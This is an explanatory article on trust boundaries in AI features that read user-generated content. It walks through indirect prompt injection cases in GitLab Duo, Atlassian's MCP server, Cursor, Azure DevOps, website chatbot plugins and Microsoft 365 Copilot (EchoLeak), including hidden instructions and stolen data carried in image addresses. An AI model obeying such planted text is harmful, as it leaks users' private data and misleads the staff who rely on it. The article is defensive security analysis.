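# Trust boundaries in AI features that read user-generated content

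## How an AI feature inside a product assembles what the model reads

An embedded AI feature is an assistant, summary button or agent built into a product such as a help desk, a code host or an office suite. It runs on a large language model, a program trained to continue whatever text it receives. Much of that text is user-generated content, meaning the comments, tickets, reviews, emails and documents added by people other than the product's maker. The feature works for one person and has that person's access, but it reads what many other people wrote. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, an attack that Microsoft (2025) ranks among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

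The model's context is everything it reads for one request. It includes the developers' instructions, the user's request, any content the product retrieves, and the results of any tools the model uses. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a search or a command to send a message.

### One request in a help desk

A fictional online shop sells coffee machines and answers customers through a help desk. A customer writes a ticket about a leaking machine and later adds two comments. A support worker opens the ticket and clicks "Summarize ticket", a suggested prompt (a ready-made request that the product offers as a button). The click sets off five steps.

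1. The product fetches the request behind the button, which its developers wrote in advance, and puts their standing instructions in front of it.
2. It gathers the ticket, the comments and a few past tickets that a search ranks as similar. The search runs with the support worker's permissions, so it can return any ticket that this worker could open by hand.
3. It joins all of this into one context and sends it to the model.
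4. The model writes an answer. On the way it may call a tool, since this assistant can also search all tickets and post replies to customers. The result of each call goes back into the context, and the model carries on from there.
5. The support worker's browser displays the answer, with whatever links and images it contains.

Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, offers ticket summaries of up to 100 words. The feature is on unless someone turns it off. By default it uses every public comment on a ticket, and an administrator can choose to include internal staff notes. Another Zendesk feature draws on similar tickets. According to Microsoft, its 365 Copilot assistant takes the user's prompt, adds material from the emails, chats and documents available to that user (a step called grounding), sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response.

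Copilot reads only what the signed-in user has permission to read, so an employee cannot use it to open a colleague's private files. But the rule does not restrict who wrote the text. Copilot can still read an email from a stranger or a ticket from an angry or dishonest customer, because the employee has permission to read both.

### Where authority changes hands

In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties with different authority and where the system should check or restrict it. The help desk has at least five trust boundaries. Engineers mark them with dotted lines in threat modelling, the practice of drawing a system to find its weak points. The examples in Microsoft's *Trust boundary* are firewalls, connections to outside services and the parts of a system that only administrators can use.

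| Point in the request | Whose text | Whose authority |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket and its comments enter the context | The customer's | The support worker's, since the model runs on the worker's behalf |
| Similar past tickets enter the context | Other customers', perhaps from years ago | The support worker's |
| The model calls the search tool | A query that the model wrote after reading customers' text | The worker's right to search every ticket |
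| The model posts a reply | A message that the model wrote after reading customers' text | The worker's right to write in the shop's name |
| The browser displays the answer | An answer that draws on all of the above | The worker's browser, which loads images from the addresses it finds |

The second row is easy to overlook because its text can come from people who have no part in the current conversation. While summarizing one person's complaint, the model can read a message that someone else sent the shop two years ago.

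Marking a trust boundary with a dotted line does not enforce it. The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* compares the term with a stricter one, "security boundary", which Mark Russinovich of Microsoft defined as a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorizes it. The simplest version of the help desk has five trust boundaries, and by that definition the only security boundary at any of them is the permission check on the search. Code hosts are in the same position. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists issues, comments and the descriptions of proposed code changes as places where an attacker can leave instructions, and the company's chat agents have the same access to GitLab resources as the user who starts them.

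### One sequence, with no enforced line

Products label the customer's text as data so that the model will treat it as data. This doesn't always work, because the labels reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as the text they mark.

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An application usually supplies its material as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant) and some content. Software then converts the list into a single sequence, with special tokens to show where each message starts or ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens" and shows two chat models, fine-tuned from the same base model, that use quite different markers for the user's turn. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training, and nothing in the architecture forces a model to refuse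 an instruction because it came after one marker rather than another.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the poor separation of instructions from data to the model's first layer, where each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in all later calculations. The word "refund" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developers' instructions or from a customer's comment, so the model has to infer from context whether a passage is an instruction to follow or data to process. *ASIDE* proposes giving the two kinds of token different embeddings. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding *E*, while a data token gets *R·E*, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. This works only if the application can identify which tokens are instructions and which are data.

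The rotation was tested on open models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained without any examples of attacks. Averaged across models, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of text tasks and from 45% to 36% on a harder one, so the missing distinction explains part of the problem. But the rotation only marks which tokens are data. The model still has to learn to ignore instructions in the data, and on the harder benchmark it failed to do so more than a third of the time. Labels are even weaker in ordinary models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that these models judge where text comes from more by how it sounds than by its label.

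Databases once had a similar weakness, which parameterized queries have largely removed. Suppose the help desk looks up a customer by name. If the program pastes the name into the text of a database command, someone can change what the command does by entering a fragment of command language in the name field. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. A parameterized query prevents it by fixing the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and then passing the name as a separate value. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the database then always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user enters. If someone enters commands as a name, the database only searches for a customer with that name.

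A model's context has no placeholder that separates data from instructions, because the model only predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals that many people with web security experience assume the two attacks are alike and so expect a similar fix. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions or highlight which parts of the text are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between them. David C thinks it very possible that the problem will never be fully fixed. Microsoft likewise advises builders to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

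The analogy is still useful for understanding the cause. In both cases, a developer joins trusted and untrusted text into one string and then relies on a boundary between them that the string doesn't preserve. The analogy is not useful for finding a fix, because a database command has a formal grammar in which a value can have a fixed place. A request to summarize a complaint has no such grammar, and the model must interpret the complaint to summarize it.

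### Indirect prompt injection

Early work on attacking language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model later reads while serving another person. They showed that it worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications that they built on GPT-4. An attacker could put the instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, or email them to the victim. They argued that processing retrieved text could amount to running a stranger's code.

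In the help desk example, the attacker is a customer who has no staff account and never touches the assistant. The customer doesn't break in, because the shop set up the ticket form for strangers to write in. The support worker isn't careless either, and clicks a button in the product as intended.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection, because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer that is the model vendor's problem. But an injection puts the user at risk, or the user's employer, or the other customers whose tickets the assistant can search.

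### The confused deputy

The underlying flaw is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

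Every part had worked as designed. The user could not have overwritten the billing file directly, and the compiler did not need to overwrite it to do its job. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", with authority from each and no way to keep the two authorities apart. A program that someone tricks into using its own authority for their purposes is therefore called a confused deputy. Rejecting every file name outside the user's own directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere, and a list of protected names would have needed an update with each new sensitive file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it only capabilities they already held.

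The help-desk assistant is a deputy in this sense, but at Tymshare the person who ran the compiler misused it, whereas here the support worker runs the assistant and a customer misdirects it. The assistant is also harder to fix. The compiler received the file name in a known slot, so a designer could attach the right authority to that slot. A model receives the worker's request and the customer's text in one sequence, and any sentence in it may affect what the model does next. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that builders can reduce the risk but not remove it.

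### Theft, wrong answers and unwanted actions

How much damage a misdirected assistant can do depends on what surrounds the model. For the theft of data, Willison named three conditions in June 2025 and called them the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off.

The last of these, a way out, is any path by which data can leave the product. The help desk meets all three conditions. The assistant can search every customer's tickets, it reads text from anyone who fills in the form, and it can post a reply that the attacker will read. Removing the reply tool would not be enough, because the browser still displays the answer. If the answer contains an image whose address points to the attacker's server, the browser contacts that server to load the image, and the address can hold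 the stolen text. Microsoft describes this route and notes that the user need not click anything. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison covered in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, met the same three conditions.

Theft is only one possible result, and the others have fewer requirements. Untrusted content alone can cause a wrong answer. For example, a ticket could lead the model to report that the shop has already promised a refund. Greshake and colleagues counted such manipulation as a separate threat, since people tend to trust a fluent summary and read it instead of the original. An unwanted action, such as a misleading reply to another customer, requires a suitable tool but no access to secrets. GitLab's version of the trifecta replaces external communication with action that no human has approved, so it covers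 deleted issues as well as leaked files. A product that blocks every route for leaking data can still show its staff a false summary, so defences need to address more than theft.

### Three views on where to enforce the boundary

One view places the trust boundary in the model and its filters: developers should train models to disregard instructions in retrieved text, mark that text as data and screen it with classifiers. Microsoft takes this approach with its Spotlighting and Prompt Shields techniques, alongside other layers of defence. A second view places the boundary in the system's design. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) offer six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. The third view places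 the boundary in the model's permissions and the routes by which data can leave, on the assumption that some injections will succeed. David C recommends a simple rule for this approach, that a model reading one party's text should have no more privileges than that party.

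## How comments, tickets and reviews can steer an assistant

Before products had AI features, only people acted on comments. The software stored a comment, checked who could see it and removed any code that a browser might run. A hostile commenter could post spam or a link to a fake login page, but a person still had to read the comment and fall for it. The risk was therefore low enough for companies to let strangers post, which was useful because open-source projects want bug reports from people they have never met and shops want to hear from their customers.

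When an assistant reads comments, tickets and reviews, they become inputs to a program that has someone else's access. The settings for who can comment usually stay the same when the assistant is added. An administrator who opened a project to public comments years ago was deciding who could join a conversation, and had no reason to consider who should be able to direct the maintainers' software. But a model that reads those comments doesn't reliably distinguish them from instructions it should follow.

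### Private source code in an image address

GitLab hosts software projects, some public and some private. Users report bugs and plan work in issues, and propose code changes in merge requests, which other people review before accepting. GitLab Duo, the company's assistant, answers questions about issues and merge requests. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, explains how a stranger could use Duo to steal code from a private project.

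The researchers first tested which fields could carry instructions. They planted text in the descriptions of issues and merge requests, in comments on both, in commit messages (the short notes that developers attach to saved changes) and in source code. Duo followed the planted text in all of them. According to Legit Security, Duo reads the whole context of a page to give helpful answers, so an attacker can use whichever field is open.

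To carry out the theft, the attacker only had to propose a change to a public project, as open-source contributors do every day, and put the instructions in the code of that merge request. A human reviewer would probably have missed them, because a browser displays the formatted page while Duo reads the underlying text. Legit Security made some text invisible on GitLab's pages by colouring it white, and disguised other text with encodings that a person would not recognise.

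The victim, who also worked on a private project, asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in the public merge request. Duo ran with the victim's permissions, so it could read any merge request the victim could, even one not on the screen. The planted text directed Duo to a merge request in the private project. GitLab's permission check allowed the access because the victim was permitted to see that code.

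The code then leaked through the displayed answer. Duo writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, and GitLab's page converted each answer to HTML line by line, before the full answer had arrived. As a result, HTML that the model wrote could become a working part of the page. GitLab cleaned the answer with DOMPurify, a standard library that removes scripts and other dangerous HTML, but DOMPurify keeps image tags by default. Duo encoded the private code in the address of an image, and the victim's browser sent it to the attacker's server when it loaded the image.

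DOMPurify's default made sense for comments people write. A person who adds an image to a comment can put only what they already know in the image's address, but an assistant can put anything it has read there. Willison credited the finding to Omer Mayraz and called it yet another example of a classic attack.

An attacker could have used the same route to steal confidential issues, including reports of unfixed security flaws. Legit Security also demonstrated attacks that didn't require data to leave GitLab. It got Duo to recommend code containing a malicious package, present a dangerous link as safe, and describe a malicious merge request as harmless.

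Legit Security told GitLab about the problem on 12 February 2025. GitLab's patch stops Duo from rendering tags, such as images and forms, that point to domains outside gitlab.com. Legit Security writes that GitLab also fixed the prompt injection, but it describes only the rendering change. Ten days after Legit Security's account appeared, another researcher reported steering Duo with a comment.

### Comments that changed a code review

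GitLab had known about the general problem for more than a year by then. In March 2024 a researcher with the username joaxcar sent it a report through HackerOne, a service that passes security findings to companies. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) describes how a comment on a public issue could lead Duo to offer the victim a harmless-looking link. Clicking it sent private text to the attacker's website. In one version the text came from internal comments on the same issue, which outsiders can't see. In another it came from an issue in a private project, but the victim had to ask two questions. The injections worked about one time in three.

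joaxcar expected GitLab to have trouble preventing the injection and thought the links would be easy to deal with. GitLab could stop rendering them, allow them only to approved domains, or warn users before they left the site. The patch for Legit Security's finding a year later resembled the second suggestion, applied to images and forms.

On 16 May 2025, another researcher reported a leak that involved no attacker. In *Internal Note Leak From Gitlab Duo When Review Merge Request* (2025), rogerace described asking Duo to review a merge request in a public project, where members had left internal notes. Duo sometimes summarized these notes in its review, which anyone on the internet could read. It was more likely to do so if a note seemed important, such as a warning that the change was dangerous, or if the user asked for a summary of the comments. rogerace wasn't sure whether GitLab or a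 careless user was to blame. Duo had read the notes with the reviewer's access, and no step checked whether everyone who could read the review was also allowed to read the notes.

rogerace's next report, on 1 June, showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. In *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (2025), rogerace began with a harmless test. A comment asked Duo to start each paragraph of its review with a certain phrase. When someone later requested a review, Duo complied. Any comment above the request could affect the review, whoever had written it.

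Merge requests often contain links to confidential issues. An outsider sees only the address of such an issue, but Duo can look up its title when an authorized person requests a review. rogerace posted a comment asking Duo to include the titles of linked issues. The victim requested a review, Duo published it under the merge request, and rogerace refreshed the page to read the title. Without the comment, Duo did not fetch the title and at most reminded people to check the linked issue.

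The victim couldn't see the instruction because the comment used a link notation that displays only a short label. On the page, the comment looked like a greeting to the GitLab team. GitLab had already received a report from rogerace about this way of hiding text and closed it as merely informative. At the time, it let users do no more than hide part of their own comments, which seemed harmless when only people read them.

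GitLab (2025) released a fix on 12 November 2025 for the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-6945 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The flaw affected GitLab's Enterprise Edition from version 17.9 and received a severity score of 3.5 out of 10. The score is low because the attacker needed an account, the victim had to request a review, and the demonstrated leak was small. But a title can reveal a lot if it names a customer or an unfixed security flaw. The patch for Legit Security's attack would not have helped here, because the title leaked through a review that Duo was supposed to post and was never sent to an outside server.

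Related flaws have turned up in other parts of GitLab. According to Vulners' *BIT-GITLAB-2025-2867 Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection') in GitLab*, a crafted issue could manipulate the version of Duo that works with Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and potentially expose project data. Cyber Security News covered a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-18252, that let a user with few privileges influence the commands in an automated build because an AI agent accepted configuration from an untrusted source. Separately, GitLab now has guardrails that discourage the model from engaging with malicious comments when it summarizes a discussion.

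### A customer's ticket and an employee's assistant

The fictional coffee-machine shop has a close counterpart in Jira Service Management, the help desk sold by Atlassian. Customers submit tickets through a portal, and employees handle them with access to internal data. In May 2025 Atlassian launched a server that lets AI assistants work with its products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and tools. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, demonstrated an attack on this arrangement the following month for the security company Cato Networks. It went as follows:

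1. An outsider submits a ticket that contains instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, this person can be anonymous.
2. A support engineer uses an assistant to process the ticket. In the demonstration the assistant ran on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, and connected through Atlassian's server with the engineer's permissions.
3. The assistant follows the instructions in the ticket and collects internal data that the engineer is allowed to see.
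4. It writes the data into the ticket.
5. The outsider opens the ticket and reads the data.

As in the coffee-machine shop, the outsider never uses the assistant, and the data leaves through the ticket. A rule like GitLab's against images from unknown domains would not stop this.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a scenario that they did not carry out. An attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and submits a feature request. When a product manager answers it with an automatic reply, the assistant adds a comment to every open issue, with a link to what looks like an internal page. An employee clicks the link the next day, and the page installs malware. Because the comment appears under a colleague's name, most employees would trust it more than a message from outside.

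The Cato report shows that the path exists, but it doesn't give a success rate or compare different assistants. Cato recommends a product it sells as the remedy, which can block or flag assistants' attempts to create or edit content. Cato's researchers say the risk comes from a common design and is not specific to Atlassian. A public web search found many companies with such service portals, but Cato did not establish how many had connected an assistant.

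Atlassian holds that connecting an assistant is the customer's decision. In *A note to Atlassian customers*, it acknowledges that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and advises customers to give an assistant as little access as possible and to require approval before it changes anything. The advice is reasonable, but it assumes that someone at the customer's company knows the whole path from the public portal to the assistant. The administrator who opened the portal to the public may not know that a support engineer has since connected an assistant to it.

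In August 2025 the security company Zenity Labs showed how a support email could reach a programmer's AI agent. Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, explains that companies often connect Zendesk to Jira, Atlassian's work-tracking tool, so that support emails automatically become Jira tickets. A developer then asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to work on the ticket. In Zenity's attack, the ticket's text made the agent search the company's code for a secret and then contact an outside web address. Snyk (2025) credits the research to Marina Simakov.

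The sender of that email had no Jira account or access to the code and needed only a support address. The developer may never have seen the original message. After the automatic conversion, an email from a stranger looked like a task from a colleague. If neither product records where the text came from, the agent has no reliable way to find out.

### Hidden text in Azure DevOps

Letting a coding agent read user-generated content is riskier than letting a chat assistant read it, because a coding agent can often run programs and use files on the developer's computer. According to GitLab's documentation, an agent in a code editor has the same access to GitLab as a chat agent, plus the local working directory and an unrestricted network connection. In GitLab's example, an attacker hides instructions in a public merge request, and a developer asks the agent to review it. The agent reads the developer's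 private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and posts it as a review comment for the attacker to copy. In June 2026, Muncaster reported in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* on Tenet Security's research into attacks that could trick coding agents into running arbitrary code.

The following month, researchers at Manifold Security published a similar finding about Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. An attacker could put a hidden comment in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed code change. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article on the site of the security vendor Secure.com, reports that the pull request looked ordinary to a reviewer because the browser did not display the comment. A coding agent that fetched the description through Microsoft's MCP server also received the hidden text.

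The agent had the developer's permissions, which can cover several projects, but the attacker might have access to only one. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the hidden text could lead the agent to use those permissions to access sensitive data. In Manifold's demonstration, data leaked from projects that the agent had no reason to open.

Microsoft had already built a guardrail against injected instructions, but the server did not apply it to pull request descriptions. Aviatrix, another security company, attributes the flaw to that omission. The mistake is easy to make because a pull request has a title, a description, comments and changed files, and a server may fetch each with a separate function. A developer who protects most of these functions can still forget one, which is enough for an attacker. The attack might have worked even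 with the guardrail in place.

Attackers can also use channels other than pull requests. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, warns that someone could hide instructions in a bug report or another work item. It notes that administrators can restrict the agent to certain areas, such as repositories or wikis. They could therefore withhold bug reports from an agent that only needs to review code.

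Hidden text makes all of these attacks more practical, because otherwise a project member might notice the instructions and delete them. Showing people exactly what the model receives would help, and so would removing invisible characters before the model reads a page. But attackers don't always need to hide their instructions, because a long discussion may contain hundreds of comments, and people often ask for a summary to avoid reading them all.

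### Product reviews in website chatbots

GitLab, Atlassian and Microsoft have security teams, and researchers regularly test their products. Small shops and local organizations often add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, a ready-made component that sends visitors' questions to a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 such plugins, seven for the website software WordPress and ten that work on any site. In an archive of web pages from August 2024, they found 10,417 websites that used one of these plugins. By April 2025 there were 17,474. They checked 200 sites by hand and found only 125 working chatbots.

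A chatbot needs information from a shop's website to answer questions about the shop's products. Many chatbot plugins collect it with a scraper, a program that visits the pages and copies their text, often on a regular schedule. Kaya and colleagues installed the plugins on a test site and found that 15 of them scraped third-party content, such as customer reviews. The scrapers mostly discarded the structure of the page and kept all the visible text. A review that had its own box on the page, with a customer's name and a star rating, was therefore mixed in with the rest of the text about the product.

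Commercial models learn to give the most weight to system messages, which normally hold the developers' instructions, and the least to tool results. Seven plugins inserted the scraped text as system messages, and only one inserted it as a tool result. A review on a site using one of those seven could therefore carry as much weight as the shop's instructions, and more than a customer's messages. Most of the plugins also left the retrieved text out of the logs they show the website's owner, who would see a strange answer but not the review that caused it.

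The researchers tested whether reviews were already reaching live chatbots, without planting anything on real websites. They randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers submit reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. They then asked those 36 chatbots about the reviews, for example why a certain customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with specific details.

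The study's 13% figure counts shops whose chatbots had read customers' text, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Among the shops that displayed reviews, the share was 36%. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. All 100 shops used the same plugin, so the figure can't be generalized to every website with a chatbot.

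Kaya and colleagues tested attacks on a simulated shop built from 35 product pages of a water bottle company. They added a malicious comment to one page and had an innocent customer ask about that product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot searched the web for a rival brand and showed the customer the results. They ran the attack ten times in each configuration, on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

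| How the plugin inserted the scraped text | Success with a basic system prompt | Success with a stricter system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | 41% | 35% |
| As a tool result | 13% | 6% |

These are averages for scraped text without any tags around it. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But the comparison shows how much a plugin's developer can weaken a model's defences by putting text in the wrong place. Some attacks still worked when the plugin put the text in the right place, as a tool result, and the prompt was strict.

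Advertising a rival's water bottle is a minor harm, and chatbots that can only talk to visitors can't do much worse than mislead them. But many chatbots are gaining other abilities. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 of its chatbots with tools switched on. For 42 of these, the website's developers had made their own tools for tasks such as tracking orders or passing a conversation to an employee.

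The researchers also built UGCBuster, a tool that recovers some of the distinction between a shop's text and its customers' that the scrapers discarded. It groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML and asks a language model which groups look like user-generated content, based on signs such as usernames and timestamps. The website's owner can then exclude those groups. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts with one false positive, for about five cents a page. The plugins could therefore have used information already on the page to keep the distinction. Kaya and colleagues reported the risk from scraped content to the developers of two plugins, including the most popular one. Neither had acted when the study came out.

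### Who can write and whose access the assistant uses

The table lists the permissions in these cases. "Who can see it" refers to the visible text, since readers aren't meant to notice hidden text.

| Content | Who can write it | Who can see it | Whose authority the assistant uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a public GitLab issue or merge request | Anyone with an account who can comment on the project | Anyone | The person who asks Duo, including that person's access to private projects |
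| Code or description in a public GitLab merge request | Anyone who can propose a change | Anyone | The person who asks Duo; in a code editor, also that person's local files |
| Internal note on a GitLab merge request | Project members with access to internal notes | The same members | The person who requests the review, which may be public |
| Ticket in Jira Service Management | A customer or other outsider | That person and the support staff | The support engineer |
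| Support email that becomes a Jira ticket | Anyone who knows the support address | The sender and employees with access to the ticket | The developer who gives the ticket to a coding agent |
| Pull request description in Azure DevOps | Anyone who can open a pull request in the project | People with access to the project | The developer who runs the agent, across all the projects open to that developer |
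| Review on a shop's website | Customers, or anyone if the shop allows it | Anyone | The shop, which decides what its chatbot can read and do |

A shop's website chatbot has the same access for every visitor, so the shop can decide once what to expose. An employee's assistant has the access of whoever is using it. The same GitLab comment is almost harmless when a newcomer asks Duo about it, but much more dangerous when a maintainer with access to private projects does. Attackers don't need to know in advance who will ask, because they can leave the comment in place and wait for someone with more access.

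The internal note is unusual too, because only trusted people can write it. It leaks when the assistant repeats it to people who aren't allowed to see it, even though no one has tried to mislead the assistant. Restricting who can write would not prevent this, so the product also has to check who will read the answer.

For the other rows, the obvious remedy is to restrict who can write. A company can do this for some internal projects, but a help desk that rejects messages from strangers can't serve new customers, and an open-source project that closes merge requests to outsiders loses their contributions. GitLab rated the comment flaw low severity partly because the attacker needed an account, but almost anyone can create one on a public code host.

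## Automatic context, suggested prompts and pre-filled links

A product that has to accept text from strangers can still limit how often its assistant reads that text, but convenience features tend to make the assistant read it more often. People find an assistant more useful if it looks up relevant documents by itself, offers suggested questions as buttons, or opens from a link with the question already filled in. Each of these features removes a decision the user would otherwise have made.

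| How the request starts | Who writes the request | Who picks the content |
|---|---|---|
| The user attaches a document and asks about it | The user | The user |
| The product retrieves content automatically | The user | The product |
| The user clicks a suggested prompt | The product's developers | The product |
| The user clicks a pre-filled link | Whoever made the link | The product, following the linked request |
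| An agent acts unasked | Nobody | The agent |

### An unopened email and an ordinary question

In January 2025 researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that Microsoft 365 Copilot's automatic search of emails, files and chats let a stranger steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack on behalf of the team that found it. The data took the following path:

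1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions. The employee doesn't need to open it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, such as how to arrange a leave of absence.
3. Copilot's search ranks part of the email as relevant and adds it to the context, next to the company's own documents.
4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the address of an image in its answer.
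5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Its request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which contacts the attacker's server and passes on the address with the stolen data in it.

At most, the employee might notice a broken image. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee couldn't tell from the answer where the problem came from.

The attack is "zero-click" in the sense that the victim never opens or clicks anything from the attacker, but someone still has to ask Copilot a question that brings the attacker's email into the context. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, lists the victim's occasional use of Copilot among the conditions for the attack. Cybersecurity Dive's report that the attack worked without the target having to do anything is therefore slightly too strong.

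The employee's question retrieved both the attacker's email and the confidential documents that the email's instructions then exposed. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and whatever the search had just found. A search that selects text by topic is likely to return a malicious email about salaries alongside the real salary documents, because both match the same question.

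The attacker can't see the question in advance, so Ravia's team wrote one long email with separate parts on common workplace subjects, such as starting a new job and taking leave. Search systems of this kind often split long texts into pieces and compare the meaning of each piece with the question, so one email could match many questions. In the team's demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. They did this without knowing exactly how Copilot's search worked.

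Microsoft already had several defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy limited the sites from which images could load. The attack got past all of them. According to Ravia, administrators had no setting that would have prevented it.

Aim reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft took five months to fix it. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found more problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public catalogue, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Gruss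 knew of no evidence that anyone had been targeted.

Microsoft (2026) has since announced a filter for its email security product, Defender for Office 365, that scans for injected instructions and quarantines messages it flags with high confidence. It has been on by default since early July 2026 for customers on the higher-priced plans. Copilot's search can't return quarantined messages, but it can still return any that the filter misses.

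### What "LLM scope violation" means

Ravia considers "indirect prompt injection" too broad a name for what happened in EchoLeak and proposes "large language model (LLM) scope violation". In a scope violation, an attacker's instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data was the company's own. Ravia hopes that a precise name will help people build precise defences, and offers "stack overflow" as a precedent. "Buffer overflow" is a good name for a large family of memory errors, but engineers needed the idea of a stack overflow, one particular kind, to develop a protection against it.

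"Injection" refers to how a stranger's instructions get into the model, and "scope violation" refers to the data those instructions then reach. If the email had only led Copilot to give the employee a false account of the leave policy, that would have been an injection but not a scope violation, because the instructions would not have reached any internal data.

Goldman's article explains the term as tricking a model into handling data beyond what it is authorized or intended to handle. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so no permission check failed, although this explanation could suggest that one did. The email lacked authority, because a message from a stranger should not affect what happens to internal documents.

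The term "scope violation" is more useful for describing the problem than for fixing it. Blocking scope violations directly would require a record of which passage in the context caused each part of the answer, and a model that processes everything as one sequence doesn't keep one.

### Buttons that ask the question

Users still write the question when retrieval is automatic, but the product's developers write suggested prompts. The text of a suggested prompt is therefore as trustworthy as the product itself, although the content it gathers is not. For example, when the support worker in the coffee-machine shop clicks "Summarize ticket", nothing is wrong with the request, but a customer wrote the ticket.

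The security company Permiso documented this problem in Microsoft's email summaries. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways to have Copilot summarize an email: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, a Copilot chat panel beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. The test emails contained added instructions, which an attacker could hide from a human reader. When the attack worked, the summary ended with a fake security alert and a link.

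The Outlook button refused to summarize an email with an obvious injection. With longer, more realistic emails it was less predictable, sometimes giving a normal summary and sometimes including traces of the planted text. The chat panel was usually more cautious, although it followed the hidden instructions in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text to an otherwise normal summary. Permiso gives no success rates, so this ranking is rough.

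In one test, a request to summarize an email led Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put them into a link in the summary. If the user had clicked the link, the messages would have gone to the attacker. Permiso reported the flaw, listed as CVE-2026-26133, on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within a week, and fixes had reached all affected products by 11 March.

Permiso mainly worries that people will believe an alert in Copilot's summary that they would ignore in the email. Many employees have learned to be suspicious of emails, but not of a summary panel their employer provides. This is plausible, but Permiso tested only Copilot, not whether users respond this way.

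The Permiso case shows that a stranger's email can shape a one-click summary, but not that buttons are riskier than typed requests. The Outlook button was not the weakest of the three. The wider argument against suggested prompts combines evidence and reasoning.

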